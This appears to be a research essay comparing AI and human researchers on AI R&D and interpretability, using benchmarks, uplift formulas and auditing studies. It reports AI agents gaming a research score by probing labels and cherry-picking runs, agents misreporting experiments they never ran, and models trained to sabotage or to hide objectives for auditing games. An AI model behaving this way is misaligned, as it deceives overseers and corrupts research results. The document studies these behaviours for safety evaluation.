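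### Where interpretability falls

Several of the obstacles hardly apply to interpretability. Its experiments run on computers, and the companies that would automate it own the models it studies and have its code and records. An AI that can run training experiments can probably run interpretability experiments too. Parity in interpretability should therefore follow parity in LLM development more closely than parity in robot control does.

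The exception is feedback, which is less direct in alignment research, the effort to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Someone improving a model's abilities can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Someone who wants to know whether a powerful model would misbehave after release has to rely on what the paper classes as indirect evidence, such as readings of the model's internals. Deciding what those readings imply about future behaviour is a fuzzy task, and human judgement about it may be systematically wrong.

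Some interpretability problems do have clear tests. A researcher who thinks a certain part of a model retrieves a certain fact can disable that part and see whether the model still produces the fact. AI can practise on such problems and get reliable scores, much as it can in LLM development. It is harder to decide whether an explanation covers everything that matters, or which explanations are worth having. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in neighbouring work. Its automated researchers dealt with ten failures that benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure, and the paper warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

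So AI could reach parity on crisp interpretability tasks at about the same time as in LLM development, and on whole interpretability projects some time later. Poor feedback could also distort the recorded date of parity. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training AI to win human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, so a panel judging interpretability reports by eye might declare parity before AI had reached it.

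### What one automated field does for the whole

Even complete automation of interpretability would do little for the pace of AI research if the rest of the work went on as before. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs running on several processors, gives the arithmetic. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and everything else stays the same, then

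speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose that interpretability takes up 10% of research effort and AI automates it fully, so that it takes no time at all. The term *s*/*k* disappears, leaving 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so AI research goes about 11% faster. Making interpretability only ten times as fast would give 1.10, which is almost all of the benefit. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a similar example from chip design, in which speeding up a fifth of the work twentyfold makes the whole 1.235 times as fast, compared with 1.25 times if that fifth took no time. To double the pace of research this way, AI would have to take over at least half of the work.

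*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the formula to any number of parts, each with its own share *w* and speed-up *k*:

speed-up = 1 / (*w*₁/*k*₁ + *w*₂/*k*₂ + …)

If the five fields in the earlier example each account for a fifth of the work and four of them become ten times as fast, AI research as a whole becomes 3.6 times as fast. The unchanged field's share of the total time rises from 20% to 71%. As long as progress requires all five fields, the overall pace depends mostly on whichever one lags.

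The main weakness of this arithmetic is that Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed list of jobs done one after another, which it often isn't. A slow interpretability team, for instance, need not hold up progress on benchmarks. People can also do more of whatever work has become easier. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, notes as a counterpoint that they may use the agents to take on more routine problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

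Kwa (2026) found evidence against the strict version of the law in figures from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, then making coding instantaneous would at most double both the research done and the code needed. An eightfold increase means that contributors found uses for the extra code, or that much of it was padding or hardly worth writing. After allowing for some padding and low-value code, Kwa estimated that coding agents multiply a researcher's total output by roughly 2.5, more than the factor of two that the strict law allows. Bottlenecks still appear, and people at Anthropic now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

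### How much uplift it takes to double progress

Anthropic's threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress, but a company can most easily measure productivity uplift among its staff. In a survey reported in the April system card, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI. The geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic said it took the figure seriously but concluded that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need compute to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through staff uplift would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude" larger, which suggests about fortyfold.

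Ryan Greenblatt disputed that estimate in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He interpreted uplift as serial labour acceleration, the same equivalent speed-up of employees that defines his 3x and 10x AIs. If *L* is that speed-up and *C* is the factor by which compute for experiments increases, his formula for the pace of AI research is

pace = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

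With compute unchanged, an *L* of 4 makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes only two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster employees don't affect. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling it takes an *L* of about 5.3. An *L* of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast, although Greenblatt trusts the formula only for values of *L* below about 30.

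The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour, which nobody knows well. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, an uplift of 3.7 would double overall progress, and with 0.3 it would take 21. An exponent of about 0.25 would give 40. Greenblatt says the AI Futures Project's model requires an uplift of about 8. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula and gets about 3.5, but this is the uplift needed to double the pace of research alone, without counting the growth of training runs. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

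Anthropic and Greenblatt may also mean different things by uplift. Employees who say AI makes them four times as productive could be thinking of the tasks they do now, some of which they would never have bothered with before. METR (2026) surveyed AI users and tried to separate these meanings by asking about both speed and the value of what they produced. Greenblatt guessed that the true serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, which by his formula makes overall progress less than 1.2 times as fast. So he agreed with Anthropic that progress had not doubled. But if he came to believe the figure of 4, he would move his median date for the automated coder from about four years away to about 1.3.

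When AI reaches a milestone in only one field, even less of the speed-up carries over to overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress. Fully automating interpretability would help less. If it freed 10% of research labour for other work, labour there would grow by 11%, which by Greenblatt's formula would speed up overall progress by about 4%. Forecasters who expect parity in interpretability to speed up AI noticeably must therefore expect it to do more than free labour, for example by producing discoveries that help other researchers train better models or an AI that can also do those researchers' jobs.

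### Why the same result persuades some people and not others

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Some pictured a productivity multiplier that grows as AI takes on more of the work and soon overcomes whatever was hard to automate. In a variant, AI also takes on more of the work, but each advance yields too little to keep the process going, and AI's abilities level off. Others thought in terms of Amdahl's law, in which the work AI can't do limits the pace of progress. The last picture was an expanding pie, in which progress may be very fast but keeps creating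 new kinds of work that only people can do.

The report concludes that new data may not settle the matter, since each side can explain away results that don't fit its view. At the time, the best models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict quick improvement once someone fixed it. A rising share of automated tasks could also mean either that AI will soon help automate the rest, or that the tasks automated so far were unusually easy to describe and check. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and note that many observers see agents contributing to advanced research but taking only the low-hanging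 fruit.

Parity in interpretability would draw the same range of reactions. A believer in the multiplier would take it as an early sign that every field was about to reach parity. A believer in Amdahl's law would ask whether the panel had tested only the crisp tasks, and a believer in the expanding pie would expect interpretability researchers to be busy with new problems within a year. In the five-field example, these people disagree about which row of the table to use, and one field's result isn't enough to settle the question. Results from several fields could settle it, particularly if the fields were named beforehand and the dates recorded. Parity in three unlike fields within a few months would be evidence for a shared pace. Toner and colleagues also suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, which bears on transfer.

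### Equivalent for one purpose and not for another

Whether parity in LLM development can stand for parity in all of AI research depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast of when AI might start to accelerate its own development can use parity in LLM development as the milestone, because in Cunningham and colleagues' model this acceleration depends only on narrow capabilities. It would be a mistake to wait for parity in robot control or in every small subfield. A government planning for the effects on laboratories and jobs outside AI companies needs a broader milestone. Toner and colleagues note that if AI has to gather data and learn by trial and error in each new domain, there will be a delay after AI companies automate their own research, and that delay could give governments time to respond.

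A company that intends to rely on AI to check whether its next model is safe has to forecast when AI will reach parity in interpretability. A forecast of parity in LLM development is a poor substitute and could even lead the company to the wrong conclusion. If parity in LLM development comes two years before parity in interpretability, the company will spend those two years producing new models faster than its human researchers can work out what is going on inside them.

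## Head-to-head tests of AI and human researchers

The most direct way to test whether AI matches human researchers is to give both the same work and compare the results. In one such test, AI agents scored four times as high as two Anthropic researchers. The strength of such evidence depends on the people chosen, the scoring method, and how much time and money each side had.

### RE-Bench and the size of the budget

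METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, in 2024. One task is to train GPT-2 further so that it answers questions, and another is to run an experiment on scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers make them larger and train them for longer. In METR's first comparison, AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored higher when both had eight. An agent can write and run code within minutes, while a person needs part of the first two hours to understand the problem. People then gained more from the extra time. Whether AI matched researchers on RE-Bench in 2024 therefore depended on the time budget, and a forecast that didn't specify one could have been judged either right or wrong.

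Google tested its model on the five tasks that don't need internet access, with 32 hours for each (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). The agent made 16 separate two-hour attempts at each task, and Google generally counted the best one. This suits an agent well, since a person can't try a problem 16 times without remembering the earlier attempts. For the scaling experiment, Google averaged the attempts instead, because the agent couldn't see its scores and so couldn't pick its best attempt.

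Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as its predecessors on two of the tasks and about the same on the rest. Its total was well below the level at which Google would investigate whether the model had reached the milestone of being able to replace "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at a similar cost. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's successor made further gains on machine-learning research but set off no new alerts.

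Google points out that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a low score is good evidence that the milestone is some way off, but a high score wouldn't show that AI had reached it. Even with a perfect test, the word "any" would be ambiguous. It could mean that one automated team is enough or that every team must be automatable. An interpretability team might not count under either reading, since its work isn't focused on improving capabilities.

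### Competitions and speed records

MLE-bench, another test of AI agents, compares them with a much larger group of people. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models, and it scores agents against the results that won medals at the time. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports an agent that beat the median human entry in 84% of the competitions. It won medals in 70.7% of them when it had 24 hours for each and in 76% when it had 48.

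These results are enough to resolve a forecast that AI will beat the median Kaggle entrant in most past competitions. They are weaker evidence of how AI compares with human AI researchers, because anyone can enter a Kaggle competition and the leaderboard doesn't show how long people worked. *1GC-7RC* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, also points out that many of the competitions are more about handling data than designing models.

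METR has since tried comparing costs instead of hours. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, and cost roughly $2,500.

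Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. At the human rate, that sum would buy an improvement of about 4%. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimated the six models' expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,300. The estimated cost of human progress is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. But as in 2024, AI did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

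AI looks much stronger on a similar task that Anthropic uses. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The main difference from the speedrun is probably the starting point. Volunteers had spent almost two years removing inefficiencies from the speedrun code, whereas Anthropic's code still had plenty of them, and Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on this. AI would therefore meet a milestone of "superhuman at making training code faster" on Anthropic's code but miss it on the speedrun code.

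### What a time horizon measures

RE-Bench compares scores on a few tasks. A time horizon summarises results on many, and people and AI play different roles in it. METR times people on each task, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time *t*. A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If *b* were 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of only three.

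METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. This doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours or can stand in for an employee for a day and a half. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from five hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and too few were left to show where it would start to fail. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

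Equal proportional increases in the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone extrapolating a past doubling time should check which part of the range it came from.

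The larger problem is the choice of tasks. Lee notes that the tasks behind the METR estimates are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, people often have to find out what needs doing, depend on colleagues and change their goals, and they often disagree about whether the result is any good. In interpretability, fixing a bug in software that traces signals through a model would fit easily into a suite like METR's, but working out why two tracing methods give different explanations of the same answer would not.

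Even for code, passing an automatic check is a lower standard than satisfying the people who will use it. METR found that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a popular test of fixing real bugs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle inside AI companies.

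METR revised its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast that a model will reach a 50% horizon of 200 hours is easy to resolve if it names the suite, but it isn't a forecast of parity with any group of researchers.

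### Nine agents on an open safety problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test that was much closer to a research project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Safety researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the human supervisors, and a model with about eight times as many parameters stood in for the more capable AI.

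The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The small model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the larger one had to learn from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

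Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. In the invented example, the researchers' student would be right about 65% of the time and the agents' student about 79%.

The researchers tuned published methods to provide a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked far longer, for 800 hours, compared with 112 for two people working eight hours a day for a week. The costs were closer. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, the researchers' 112 hours would cost $16,800, not counting computing. The agents did much better for roughly the same money, but nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved with 800 hours and the freedom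 to invent new methods.

People chose the problem and the score, built the datasets, and gave the agents working code for the earlier methods. They also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did considerably worse, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human baseline. The agents themselves proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. When people prescribed a sequence of steps, the agents' results got worse.

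One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, drew on interpretability. It used a signal inside the larger model that seemed to track the right answer, and favoured training examples where this signal agreed with the teacher. The agent used the signal to raise a score but didn't have to explain what the signal was, and that explanation is much of what an interpretability researcher would want.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some changed the label on a single example and watched whether the score rose to work out the correct answer. Others trained with many random starting values and kept the run that happened to score highest. On a coding task, where the model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Wen and colleagues had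 not foreseen any of these methods, and they found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

Because of this, the tests on new material matter more than the 0.97, and they show that the agents' methods can generalize, but not to every task. The researchers applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding data, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

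A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, which was not the highest. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the best method would perform, since that method may never have been tested this way.

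This study could resolve a forecast that AI will take an assigned research problem from hypothesis to result and beat a stated human score. It isn't enough to resolve a forecast that AI will match safety researchers, because two people tuning old methods are too weak a baseline and the problem was unusually easy to score. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

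### Twenty-eight researchers without a second attempt

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a better-qualified human group. It collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had published on at least one of the failures in the study, such as deception or flattering the user. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a training method. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours. Their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas, and they took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

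Two features of the design favoured the agents. They tested roughly 150 methods per failure and reported the best, which tends to include some luck. They also saw their results, while the human researchers submitted ideas and never saw a result. Feedback matters a great deal here because the scoring rule gives a method zero if it fails to improve even one of the three to five benchmarks, or if it damages the model's general abilities. An agent that got a zero could find out why and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the ability check with a score above zero. Chen and colleagues decline to call the result a direct comparison for this reason.

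The size of the AI lead also depends on which human result is used for comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average across several runs, while first attempts by six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those six attempts.

The study also bears on research taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 further runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. This suggests that an experienced person's advice on where to start adds little once a problem has a score and a literature. It doesn't show that agents could do without human ideas altogether, because both sets had access to the same survey of earlier human work.

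The study's last experiment compared Claude Sonnet 5's work with that of a whole company, Anthropic. Sonnet 5 had to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit. Anthropic's full alignment training, which produced the released model, closed 72%. This is better evidence of practical value than the failed trial in April. But Sonnet 5 worked directly to improve the audit score, and the audit covered only ten kinds of misbehaviour, while Anthropic's training has to deal with many others.

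### Who picks the better next step

All these experiments judge a finished method by its score. Anthropic has also tried to compare the decisions made along the way. It looked at sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that held up the work. It then gave various Claude models the session up to each of those moments and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

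Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%. With 129 moments, chance could move either figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Claude's 64% win rate comes only from moments at which a person had chosen badly, so it doesn't mean that Claude makes better research decisions than Anthropic's staff. As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held for all decisions, Claude would win half of them only if about 68% of the researchers' choices were bad. With equal numbers of good and bad choices, it would win 42%. Anthropic says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses it to track models over time.

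The judging also has two weaknesses. The judge was given the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody carried out Claude's proposal, so a plausible suggestion that would have wasted time could still be rated better. The judge was also a Claude model assessing other Claude models. A test that could show whether AI has met a milestone for research judgement would sample decisions at random, hide which proposals came from AI, and carry out both the human's and the AI's proposals to compare the results.

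One earlier experiment does use real outcomes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human experts. The benchmark results determined which predictions were right, so the test didn't rely on judges' opinions. But the ideas were supplied in advance, and benchmark performance was the only measure of success.

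### Problems without a ready-made score

The strongest results for AI come from problems for which people had already defined a numerical score. Defining that score is a large part of research and can be the hardest part. For example, before agents could work on deception, someone had to decide what counts as deception in a language model and build tests that detect it.

METR's November update includes a task of this kind, in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and people still set them, but they suggest that AI's lead on scored problems doesn't yet extend to deciding what is worth measuring.

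Chan and colleagues recommend randomised trials that compare AI with people, and would use them to check whether safety research is falling behind as other AI research speeds up. They acknowledge that such trials take much more effort than ordinary benchmarks. If ten interpretability specialists each spent three months on a project of their own choosing, their time alone would cost about $780,000 at $150 an hour. Expert reviewers would then have to compare ten unrelated findings with the AI's work, without a score to rely on.

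## Interpretability as the test case

An interpretability researcher chooses a question about a model, builds or adapts tools to look inside it, and forms a hypothesis about the mechanism behind some behaviour. The researcher then tests the hypothesis by changing the model's internals, judges whether the explanation is true, and tries to use it. Studies now provide a fair amount of evidence on how well AI forms and tests hypotheses, less on how well it judges explanations, and almost none on whether it can pick a question worth asking. Few of these studies had people do the same work under the same conditions.

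### Describing neurons and features

Automated interpretability started with neurons, the basic units of a neural network. In 2023 OpenAI had a language model look at the text that activated a neuron in another model and describe what the neuron seemed to respond to. People designed that procedure, whereas MAIA, an agent from 2024, designed its own experiments and revised its hypotheses as results came in. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares MAIA's approach to the way human researchers work.

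Many later systems describe features instead of neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Portuguese text. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that both searches for features and tests competing explanations of them.

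Feature description has produced one of the few direct comparisons between automated systems and human experts. *Automating interpretability with agents* compared experts with Delphi, a standard automated pipeline, and with an agent that could test its hypotheses on the model. The agent matched Delphi's scores, and the experts scored worse than both, although they had the full toolkit of Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. But when the researchers read automated descriptions of 50 features, they judged that 38% failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were wrong, and some described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. The score is probably a poor measure of how good a description is, since a pipeline can outscore experts even when more than a third of its descriptions fail.

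### Explaining how the parts of a circuit work together

A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task inside a model, and explaining it means identifying what each component does. In the best-known example, a model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Human researchers found that some of the model's attention heads, which move information between words, detect the repeated name. Others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining one.

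Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already analyzed in published work, but not the components' roles. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and another model judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. They often did, but a version that ran no experiments of its own and only interpreted a fixed batch of results did about as well. Claude could also recite much of the published Mary-and-John analysis from memory, including the numbers of individual heads. Memory can't explain the whole result, because accuracy fell sharply once the researchers replaced more than about 70% of the experimental signal with noise.

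The same team also compared the agent with experts without treating the experts' answers as correct. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change what the model does. The researchers used these swaps to score how well a grouping sorts heads by function, from −1 to 1. Averaged over five circuits, random groupings scored −0.24, the agent's −0.01 and the experts' 0.13. The experts beat the agent's average on every circuit, although the agent's best run beat them on three. This is good evidence that the agent was behind specialists, but it used Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and newer models may do better.

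*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the memory problem by testing agents on 84 small networks built to carry out short programs, such as counting or sorting. The programs determine the true role of each of the 163 components. Agents had to assign each component one of five roles, and the best agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79% right. Always guessing the most common role would have scored 44%. Written descriptions were harder, and no model averaged more than 0.59 out of 1.

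The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fit their observations. More of the failures came later, when a model planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed, or never settled on an answer. GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 93% for Sonnet 4.6. People checked the scoring but didn't attempt the tasks, so the study shows which parts of the work are hard for AI, but not how far it is from matching human researchers.

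### Testing an explanation by changing the model

A feature that responds to Portuguese might help a model write Portuguese, or it might only be active when the model does so. Researchers can find out by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's internal activity and seeing whether the output changes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on this kind of work. For each of 20 concepts, an agent wrote test sentences, compared how strongly candidate features responded, and chose one feature from a dictionary of 131,072. The benchmark then scored the choice alongside a reference feature from human experts.

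The steering score depends on how strongly the model's output expresses the concept, which an AI judge rated from 0 to 4:

steering = 100 × (*T*(feature) − max(*T*(none), *T*(random))) / 4

Here *T* is the average rating when the researchers add the chosen feature, nothing, or a random direction of the same size. A negative result counts as zero. The overall score is the average of the steering score and two other measures.

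| Measure | Expert reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| How prominently the feature responds to the concept | 100.0 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| How well it separates the concept from similar text | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The best agents were close to the experts at finding a feature that responds selectively, but their features had little more than half the effect of the experts' features on what the model wrote. Part of the problem was that agents sometimes misread their test results. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a "cat" feature, it found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats, but rejected it after seeing that it also responded to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". When looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote equally sensible comparison sentences, but chose a feature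 that responded more strongly to the English sentence than to the Portuguese one.

The expert reference is a stored answer, and some of the reference features came from public presets, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a specialist would do in the same time. The steering comparison was also slightly uneven, because Tan and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features to limit garbled output but kept a preset strength for the experts' features. The steering gap is large enough that this probably doesn't explain all of it. The ten models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026.

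### Judging whether an explanation is true

AI may be closest to human experts at finding mistakes in interpretability research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an AI reviewer check 30 projects, 20 produced by agents and ten by people. The reviewer read each report, ran the code, tried to reproduce the results, and tested whether they held for new models or data. Human experts using the same checklist spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project and found 87 failures. The AI reviewer caught 67 of these and reported 51 more that the experts had missed.

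The human baseline is limited because three of the paper's authors did all the expert reviewing, with one person per project. Many of the extra failures were also the kind a patient reviewer would find, such as a missing file or an undocumented rule for selecting data. Deciding whether a reproducible result supports the explanation built on it is harder to reduce to a checklist. The AI reviewer's agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45% when it couldn't run the code. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, gives one reason. Research agents sometimes report an ablation (disabling a component to see what changes) when their code contains no such experiment.

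AI did worse when it had to decide which of many findings mattered. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two models they had not trained to sabotage. An AI auditor held about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then had two hours with its reports and transcripts, and classified all five models correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32.

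The AI auditor's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but those conversations were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The person found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The audit examined the models' behaviour, not their internals, so it's only indirect evidence about interpretability. But an interpretability researcher with thousands of features to look through has a similar problem.

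### Finding what someone has hidden in a model

One practical use of interpretability is to find out what is wrong with a model before its release. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The paper's own copy of the model exploited these flaws by, for example, recommending films and writing numbers with pointless decimals.

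Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that later played the same game with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to get stuck on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 75% of the time. The lower combined rate suggests that the copies tended to miss the same things, or that the right answer was hard to recognise among wrong ones.

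Four human teams are too few for a meaningful comparison with that 42%. Even if all four succeeded, the true success rate of similar teams could plausibly be below 50%. Anthropic points out that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the agent's score.

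A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), soon followed. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to confess. No human auditors took part. An agent investigated each model and could submit up to ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. When it could only chat with the model, the agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this above 50%.

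The best tools in AuditBench had a helper model generate a wide variety of prompts and collected the target model's answers, without looking inside it. Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier targets, with some exceptions. On one group of models that hid an opposition to AI regulation, a tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity raised the success rate from zero to 88%. In Anthropic's earlier auditing game, interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Whether an auditing game tests interpretability therefore depends on what its designers hid and how.

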